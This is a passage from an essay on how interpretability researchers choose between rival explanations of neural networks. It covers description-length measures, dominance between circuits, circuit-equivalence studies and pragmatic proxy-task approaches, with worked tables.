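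The guarantee of good predictions explains why. Suppose the theory gives the process that really generates the data a prior weight of w. Then the total number of extra bits it needs to encode the data, compared with someone who knows the process, is at most

log₂(1/w).

If a process has a weight w of 2^(−20) on one machine and 2^(−300) on another, the limits are 20 bits and 300 bits. Over a long enough sequence, both are negligible per observation. The guarantee requires only that w is above zero. If we rearranged the weights of the first million programs so that the longest had the largest weights, the theory would still predict well in the long run.

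We can't give infinitely many hypotheses the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite, so some must get more weight than others. But any ordering of the hypotheses can meet this requirement, including one that begins with "grue", so it doesn't show that the hypotheses we consider simple should come first. To justify choosing a short explanation, an interpreter needs to know something about networks or readers that would make a short description in a particular language valuable.

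### A restricted class of machines

Soklakov (2001), in *Complexity analysis for algorithmically simple strings*, wants to make Kolmogorov complexity precise enough for simple hypotheses. Copernicus's theory is simpler than Kepler's relative to some reference computers, so if we allow all computers, we can't say that Kepler's ellipses were simpler. Yet people judged them simpler without difficulty. Soklakov explains this by proposing that each person uses their own brain as the reference computer, and that human brains, though not identical, are similar enough to agree on fairly small differences in simplicity. He argues that biology and technology limit us to one class of reference computers, and that the theory of complexity should describe this class.

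His example of a restriction is that a more complex computer must have correspondingly shorter programs. If describing one computer takes 40 bits more than describing another, its programs must be 40 bits shorter, so that the combined length of the computer's description and the program stays the same. This would prevent the simplest kind of cheating, which is to build a favourite explanation into the machine. A machine with a two-bit codeword for a 300-bit explanation shortens the program by 298 bits, but its own description has to contain the explanation, so the total doesn't fall.

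The restriction also makes complexities easier to add. Under the usual theory, the complexity of two strings together is the complexity of one plus the complexity of the other given the first, with an error that grows logarithmically. On Soklakov's machine, the error is the same constant for every pair of sufficiently simple strings. A constant doesn't affect which total is smallest, so we could compare explanations by adding the lengths of their algorithms and mappings.

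However, Soklakov constructs the class from a universal machine fixed beforehand, and a different starting machine generally gives a different class. He also counts a pair of strings as simple only if his machine's description of it is shorter, by a set margin, than those of certain other machines. The construction therefore shows what we would gain from a restricted class, but the choice of class still needs a separate justification. The appeal to brains is an empirical reason for a choice, though it would tie simplicity to human readers.

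### Terms that we can measure

Scorzato restricts the basic terms instead of the machine. He proposes choosing the shortest formulation of a theory from those whose basic terms we can measure directly. A single direct measurement must give a central value and a connected range of error around it, so "the room is at 20 ± 1 °C" qualifies but "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C" doesn't.

This is meant to exclude terms like Ξ and "grue". Suppose we observe a green stone so close to Goodman's date that, with a clock that may be a second off, we can't tell whether the date has passed. We know the stone's colour within a narrow range, but on a scale from grue to bleen it could be at either end and nowhere in between.

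In a trained network, this restriction excludes very little. We can read each activation without measurement error, and we can calculate D₂, a learned feature or a contrived combination of a thousand neurons just as exactly. We need a different reason to treat some of these quantities as basic.

### The network's own architecture

The architecture provides such a reason. A network adds, multiplies by weights and applies fixed nonlinear functions, and we could take these operations as the basic terms. Two laboratories with the same network would then start from the same language, and neither would have chosen it to favour an explanation. The language also suits anyone who wants to know how the network gets its answers. It would no longer allow "multiply two matrices" as a single step in an explanation of the S₅ networks.

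Parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into pieces that add up to the original, keeps to this language. But there are still many ways to split them. Consider a 2×2 weight matrix that passes two numbers on unchanged. It is the sum of two rank-one pieces, one for each number:

[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. It is also the sum of a piece that passes on what the two numbers have in common and one that passes on their difference:

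[1 0; 0 1] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½].

Both decompositions have two rank-one pieces, and the original weights give no reason to prefer either. If most inputs look like (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first decomposition needs one piece per input and the second needs two. If most look like (1, 1) or (1, −1), the reverse is true. So we can use the inputs to choose between the decompositions, but only after we have decided to count active pieces.

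In practice, Bushnaq and colleagues also didn't arrive at a single set of parts using this language and a complexity penalty, although imperfect training may be part of the reason.

The architecture also doesn't determine the description language. It specifies a network's heads, neurons and weights, but not which of them should have a one-word name. If we name only the smallest operations, the description of any algorithm we would want to read becomes very long.

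### What training favours

If training produces some algorithms more often than others, we could give the more common ones shorter descriptions. An algorithm's description length would then estimate how likely training is to produce it, and anyone could check that estimate by training more networks.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory suggests a way to estimate this tendency from the weights, by measuring how much of the space of possible weights produces a nearly optimal loss. The larger this region, the fewer bits it takes to specify weights that are good enough, so the network is more compressible. The number of weights can be a poor predictor of the region's size.

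Suppose the correct output is always 0. A network with one weight, a, has a loss of a². A network with two independent inputs, each with its own weight, has a loss of a² + b². If one input passes through two weights in succession, the network multiplies it by ab, so the loss is a²b². The table shows the share of weights between −1 and 1 for which the loss is at most 0.0001, and the number of bits this share corresponds to.

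| Loss | Number of weights | Share of good weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 1 | 1% | 6.6 |
| a² + b² | 2 | 0.008% | 13.6 |
| a²b² | 2 | 5.6% | 4.2 |

The network with two successive weights takes fewer bits than the network with one weight, because either weight can be large as long as the other is close to zero. As the permitted loss ε shrinks, the share of weight settings that stay within it falls roughly in proportion to ε^r, apart from logarithmic factors. In ordinary statistical models, r is half the number of parameters, which leads to the penalty in BIC. In neural networks, r can be much smaller. A smooth change of coordinates alters the share by a limited factor but leaves r the same. Like the constant in the invariance theorem, this factor can still change which network takes fewer bits at a fixed ε.

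If training found solutions in proportion to the size of their regions, that would justify a prior that favors algorithms with larger regions when inferring what a network has learned. But the theory describes Bayesian learning, and gradient descent need not follow the same proportions, so the prediction has to be tested on each kind of network. In the S₅ networks, repeated training did favor representations with few corners.

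Training bias can't help us choose between two explanations of the same weights. Suppose one explanation of an XOR network uses "and", and the other uses De Morgan's law to replace it with "or" and "not". Both describe the same point in weight space, so the size of the region around that point can't favour one over the other, and training couldn't have produced one without the other. The same holds for rival ways of grouping the neurons of one trained network. Training bias is useful when the candidate explanations require different weights and we don't know which weights the network has, for example when we know its behaviour but can't look inside.

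McAllister discusses a similar test for scientific theories, which is to check whether theories with a certain kind of simplicity have usually turned out to be closer to the truth. He doubts that the history of science shows this pattern. Interpretability researchers can run a cleaner test, because they can build networks with known mechanisms and check which complexity measure most often selects the right one. A measure that does well on those networks might still do badly on networks that learned their mechanisms through training.

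### The reader's concepts

Most people who ask for a simple explanation want one they can understand, so the natural basic terms are the concepts they already have. Familiar concepts should have short names, and unfamiliar ones should take as many bits as their definitions require. This rules out "grue" for ordinary readers, whether or not anything is wrong with it, and would also rule out Harman's new operator unless the reader had a use for it.

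What is familiar changes over time, however. McAllister cites the philosopher Rom Harré, who observed that people often call a theory simple because they know the model behind it. A gas made of tiny billiard balls looked simple to physicists trained in Newton's mechanics. If simplicity is only familiarity, it depends on a community's history and is not evidence of truth. An interpreter who only wants to be understood can accept this, but it is a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who hold that simplicity makes an explanation more likely to be true.

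We also can't predict from a formal definition of complexity what people will find easy. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2022) argues that formal and psychological complexity are generally unrelated, and that useful measures should start from the basic representations and operations of actual learners, even if this makes explanations formally more complex. Harman considers a similar appeal to how people mentally represent hypotheses. But we can't observe those representations directly, and a person who learns to use "$" may come to represent it as a single unit too.

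For some purposes, we can count the steps a reader needs to get from the explanation to the facts they want to know, instead of guessing at this code. Renaming a contrived curve "$X" shortens the formula but not the calculation, because the reader still has to expand the $ operator to get −22 from X = 5.

The reader's language can reverse a ranking. In an example with invented numbers, explaining an S₅ network in terms of representations takes 140 bits for a reader who knows the word "representation". Explaining it in terms of cosets takes 200 bits and uses only words that everyone knows, so the first explanation is shorter for this reader. Defining "representation" takes another 500 bits, which brings the first explanation to 640 bits for a reader who doesn't know the word and makes the coset explanation shorter.

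| Reader | Representations | Cosets | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 140 | 200 | Representations |
| Newcomer, one network | 640 | 200 | Cosets |
| Newcomer, ten networks, bits per network | 190 | 200 | Representations |

The last row applies when all ten explanations are equally long and the newcomer has to learn the definition only once. The definition is worth learning if there are nine or more networks.

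### Relative and arbitrary choices

The choice between the two explanations in the table depends on who the reader is and how many networks there are, but it isn't arbitrary, because anyone who knows those two facts and accepts the code will select the same explanation. A choice of language is relative to a purpose if the purpose gives a reason for it, so that people who share the purpose should make the same choice. The choice is arbitrary if the purpose fits two languages equally well and those languages select different explanations.

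The philosopher Elliott Sober similarly argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a preference for parsimony in science always needs support from background assumptions about the subject, and that this support may be entirely different in another field. McAllister separates the form of simplicity, such as few entities or few postulates, from the degree to which a theory has it. He thinks a higher degree of a chosen form can be a sign that a theory will predict well, but the choice of form has no such backing and may be a matter of taste. For interpreters, a purpose can often be a better basis for that choice than taste. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour has a reason to count points of intervention, while someone who wants to learn what the neurons do has a reason to keep to the architecture's operations.

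A purpose rarely determines every detail of the code, though. A mathematician's vocabulary is a good reason to treat "representation" as one word, but it gives little reason to encode that word in 10 bits rather than 11. If the explanation uses the word eight times, the extra bit per use lengthens it from 140 bits to 148. It would still be shorter than a 200-bit rival, but if the coset explanation took 145 bits, the longer encoding would reverse the ranking, and nothing about the mathematician or the network would determine which encoding to use.

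## What can be agreed without a single complexity measure?

Two researchers who disagree about the last details of a code may still agree that one explanation is worse than another. They may also find that their rival explanations describe the same mechanism, that better evidence favours one, or that only one is useful for their purpose.

### Explanations that lose on every measure

Take the circuits P and Q again, and add a third circuit, R, that reproduces the network's behaviour equally well.

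| Circuit | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 6 |
| Q | 5 | 10 |
| R | 8 | 12 |

One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure in a list and better on at least one. P and Q each have fewer nodes and fewer edges than R, so both dominate it. We can drop R without deciding whether nodes or edges matter more. Neither P nor Q dominates the other, so we keep both.

The comparison also shows that two researchers who choose differently between P and Q would have to disagree about how many edges a node counts for. P has two more nodes than Q and four fewer edges, so P is simpler if a node counts for less than two edges, and Q is simpler if a node counts for more. R is never the simplest, however nodes are weighted against edges.

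Dominance can keep explanations that no exchange rate between nodes and edges would select. A circuit with 6 nodes and 9 edges would be kept because it has fewer nodes than P and fewer edges than Q. But P and Q average 6 nodes and 8 edges, so at any exchange rate at least one of them has a lower total than this circuit.

The measures on the list rule out R, but other measures might not. R also has a longer description than P and Q in both of the codes we used for them, at 53.2 bits when we list the edges and 38.5 when we name the nodes first. But suppose R's nodes are connected like the corners of a cube, which has 8 corners and 12 edges. If we add a word for "cube" to the edge-listing language, R takes only 24.4 bits, compared with 32.8 for P and 47.7 for Q, so anyone who includes this language in the list can no longer rule out R.

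A longer list of measures therefore eliminates fewer explanations. If the list included every universal machine, dominance would eliminate almost no explanations, because for any two that aren't extremely simple, we can build a machine that makes either one the simpler.

Dominance also eliminates little when explanations differ in fit, because misfit must then be one of the measures compared. An empty circuit always survives because nothing has fewer parts, and the complete network survives unless something smaller matches it exactly. All eight SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small also survive, because each larger dictionary had a lower error but a longer code.

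### Different circuits, one mechanism

We don't always need to choose between tied circuits, because they may carry out the same mechanism with different parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on a copying task. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how common they are in the models' training text, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with new words each time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

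Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words had more edges, which suggested that the circuits were specialised. To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges that appeared in only one. The added edges raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on their own condition, but had no effect without the shared edges.

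Repeated searches on the same band also gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits, yet each circuit worked about as well on the prompts from the other searches as on its own. Changing ACDC's threshold by one step changed the circuits' size by a factor of two to three, but changed the 81% to 97% figures by at most 5.5 percentage points. The researchers could therefore reach their conclusion without deciding which circuit size was right.

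To check whether these tests would detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained ten small transformers on prompts whose first token determines whether the model should copy a word or answer from a memorised table. In six of them, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules shared 21% of their edges, while circuits from repeated searches on one rule shared 79%. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

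This is good evidence against separate copying mechanisms for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that there is only one mechanism. The two rules in the control give different answers, so we expect a circuit for one to fail at the other. But two algorithms that give the same answers could both pass the transfer test, as the nearly separate IOI sheaves probably would. The researchers leave open whether the Pythia models contain several independent pathways.

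They also swapped activations between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time. But the swaps were in late layers, where the activations may represent little more than the answer. And in the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common ones, while circuits found on more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. When they repeated the study with subject-verb agreement, edges again transferred well, but the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

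### When are two algorithms the same?

To call the 75 circuits one mechanism, we have to ignore which edges carry the signal. Computer scientists face a similar decision when they compare programs. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) discusses two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One repeatedly divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder. For 21 and 6, it finds a remainder of 3, then a remainder of 0, and answers 3. The other repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. It reduces 21 to 15, 9 and 3, then reduces 6 to 3, and also answers 3.

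If "take the remainder" is a basic operation, these look like two different algorithms. But on a simple machine that represents 21 as a row of 21 marks, the most natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, so they look the same.

Blass and colleagues argue that no precise definition captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". People can reasonably disagree about particular cases, and the answer can depend on what they want the algorithm for. A series of tiny changes can also turn one algorithm into a very different one. If each change preserves the algorithm, then the first and last must be the same.

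Whether two programs are the same algorithm is a subjective judgement, according to Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*. At one extreme, every program is its own algorithm. At the other, all programs that compute the same function are the same algorithm, which would turn the tens of thousands of explanations of an XOR network into one. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), a later paper with the same title as the one by Blass and colleagues, replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance based on chains of changes that preserve what a program computes. Researchers who use such a distance still have to decide how far apart two programs can be before they count as different algorithms.

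The same decision arises for networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without first identifying it. The test makes altered copies of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, then compares activations. The score is near 1 if a network resembles its own copies no more often than it resembles the other network, and 0 if it always resembles its own copies more.

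To check the test, the researchers wrote six algorithms that determine whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four sort the list and two count. They made 100 transformers for each algorithm. The sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, but 0.01 when compared with the counting ones. With a strict cut-off, there are six different algorithms, and with a lenient one, there are roughly two. On the IOI task, models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families.

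Choosing a level at which to compare explanations brings back the problem of the description language, because both involve deciding what counts as a single step. But the problem is milder, since nobody has to decide whether the word "representation" takes 10 bits or 11, which can't affect whether two explanations match. And if each coarser level only merges steps from the finer one, explanations that match at one level also match at every coarser level. Researchers who prefer different levels can then agree on the finest level at which two explanations match.

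### Ties that better evidence can break

Two circuits may seem to compete only because the prompts involve more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows how a search can hide this. The researchers searched for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B on addition problems, on an "entity binding" task, and on an equal mixture of the two, always keeping 5% of the model's edges. In the entity binding task, the model reads which object is in which box and then completes a sentence about one of the boxes.

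| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture of tasks does at least as well on each task as the circuit specialised for that task. It shares 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the binding circuit and 28% with both. A single faithful circuit can therefore combine two mechanisms.

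Circuits can also fail to transfer between variants of the same task. Of the 136 pairs of task variants, 86 had circuits that transferred in only one direction and 7 had circuits that transferred in neither. In one model, a circuit found on prompts about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts, but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

The researchers propose grouping prompts before the search by which edges seem to matter on each prompt. This largely separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. In four of these pairs, the groups' circuits clearly explained different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The researchers had also specified how many groups the method should form.

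Grouping could resolve a tie between two circuits that each explain a different part of the data. If one circuit works for 60% of the prompts and another for the remaining 40%, neither can replace the other, so it would be a mistake to discard the larger circuit. Grouping is less likely to help with the 20 IOI sheaves, since they are accurate on nearly all the prompts.

Some equally faithful circuits differ on tests that researchers don't usually run. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits made of components with circuits made of neurons on two such tests. The component circuits were more consistent across prompts, while the neuron circuits were more specific to one task. A second attribution method gave the same pattern. With that method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 26.8 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits when the circuits consisted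 of neurons, but by only 5.4 points more when they consisted of components.

Specificity could decide between tied circuits if one of them consists mainly of parts that many tasks share. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. But specificity and consistency together don't determine which unit to use, because neither unit does better on both. Circuits of learned features, tested in one model, were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

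The search method can also cause disagreement. In one study, two attribution methods applied to the same task produced component circuits that overlapped by 23% on average, while circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% when they came from the same method. Two teams with different circuits should therefore try each other's search method before arguing about which circuit is simpler.

Nobody knew the correct explanation in these studies of language models. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* uses ten systems whose correct explanation is known, including a gas of simulated particles, a compiled transformer and the MOS 6502 processor. It pairs each system with an accepted explanation and deliberately broken versions of that explanation, then tests whether more than 30 metrics can tell the accepted one from the broken ones.

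Metrics based only on outputs could not reliably distinguish the correct explanation from broken ones, even when they add a complexity penalty, as AIC, BIC and MDL do. Many of the broken explanations predict the same outputs as the correct one, and the penalty helps only if the broken explanation is more complex.

Metrics based on interventions did better. In six experiments with subtle flaws, interchange intervention accuracy, which checks only the output after a swap, detected two. The paper's new metric, causal abstraction error, detected all six. It can also check the explanation's intermediate variables, and it disturbs the parts of the system the explanation leaves out. Without these disturbances, it missed two flaws, including a hidden common cause. About 30 interventions were enough for most systems, although errors that occur on few inputs require more.

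This metric could break a tie when two explanations disagree about what causes what, or when one wrongly treats a component as irrelevant. It might eliminate some of the 159 mappings that Méloux and colleagues found in their XOR network, which only had to predict the output. But two explanations that match the network under every intervention would still tie. The researchers made all their mappings by hand and acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated mapping could make a bad explanation pass. They leave open how to account for simplicity.

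### Choosing an explanation by its use

If the evidence can't separate two explanations, we can choose the more useful one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) links this approach to the pragmatists William James and John Dewey. For a pragmatist, two theories are equivalent if they lead to the same predictions and interventions. A circuit that allows reliable interventions is valuable even if nobody can prove it is the model's "true" computation. On this view, we need to choose between P and Q only if one of them helps us do something better.

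Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how its mechanistic interpretability team moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety goal. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing more complex ones only if these fail. This is also a preference for simplicity, but for simple methods rather than simple explanations, and performance on the proxy task shows when a more complex method is worthwhile.

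In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about this change, the team's leader, Neel Nanda (2025), cites work by the AI company Anthropic on whether a Claude model recognises that someone is testing it. Simple steering, which changes a model's activations directly, worked better in that case than complex methods. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda also praised probes as a simple, "really boring technique" that works.

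Different uses can favour different explanations, as we saw with prediction and control. Monitoring may need less than either, since a signal that appears whenever the behaviour does may be enough, without an account of how the network produces it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* cites earlier evidence that finding the components a behaviour depends on doesn't reliably show where to edit the model. So the best circuit for prediction may be a poor guide to editing.

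A useful explanation can also be wrong about the mechanism. The spurious carry mapping that Sutter and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B works for steering the model's answers. But if an engineer deleted the mapping's two directions to stop the model from carrying, the model would still add almost perfectly. The mistake matters only when someone uses the explanation for a new purpose, so successful steering doesn't reveal it.

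*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* warns that pragmatism can become an excuse for vagueness if researchers claim success on easy proxies and avoid harder questions about generalisation. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, criticises the practice of judging interpretability by a chosen downstream metric. It describes the older approach as a bet that understanding networks will be useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. A proxy task can't measure such a benefit, because someone has to specify the benefit before designing the task.

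Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, suggest uses for interpretability in which a wrong explanation is less likely to succeed: finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, detecting faulty mechanisms that make a model's outputs invalid, and predicting problems before they occur. An explanation that misstates the mechanism might still help someone correct a known error, but it would be a poor guide to errors that haven't appeared yet. An explanation is therefore better supported if it is also useful for tasks that weren't used to select it.

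### What a paper should report

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. To test a paper's claim that its explanation is the simplest one that fits, readers must be able to repeat the comparison with a different measure, which requires more information than the selected circuit and its size.

| What to report | What readers can check |
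|---|---|
| The aim, and the measures chosen before the search | Whether the researchers chose a measure that suited their result |
| All serious candidates, with complete edge lists and mappings | Whether another measure selects a different candidate |
| Nodes, edges and bits, with the code and numerical precision | Whether the ranking depends on the unit or the code |
| Fit under several ablation methods, with only the listed edges intact | Whether the circuit fits only under one kind of test |
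| Circuits from repeated searches and other versions of the task | Which parts are stable, and where the explanation stops working |
| The values of λ, and the exchange rates between units, at which the selection changes | How different a reader's preferences must be to change the result |

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three independent searches, or at least five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping only the edges that appear in most of them. This can take a lot of computing time; the 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten each.

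The researchers also recommend reporting results for each model separately as well as together. Across all their models, the share of edges common to every condition had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of the model that the circuit kept. Within individual models, the correlation averaged only 0.01. Reporting only the first figure would therefore suggest a relationship that comes almost entirely from differences between models.

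The most important result for circuits P, Q and R is that P and Q each have fewer nodes and edges than R, and that P is simpler than Q if a node counts for less than two edges. From the edge lists, a reader whose language has a word for "cube" could still discover that R has the shortest description in that language.
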